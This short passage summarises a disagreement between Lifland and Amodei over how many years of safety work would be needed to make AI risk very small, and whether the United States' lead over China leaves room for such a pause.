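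Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time people need. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up the safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so if it waited that long alone, China would overtake it. If a year or two is enough, a leading country might be able to use part of its lead for safety work. If Lifland is right, waiting two or three months per model is useful mostly as practice for a much longer wait.
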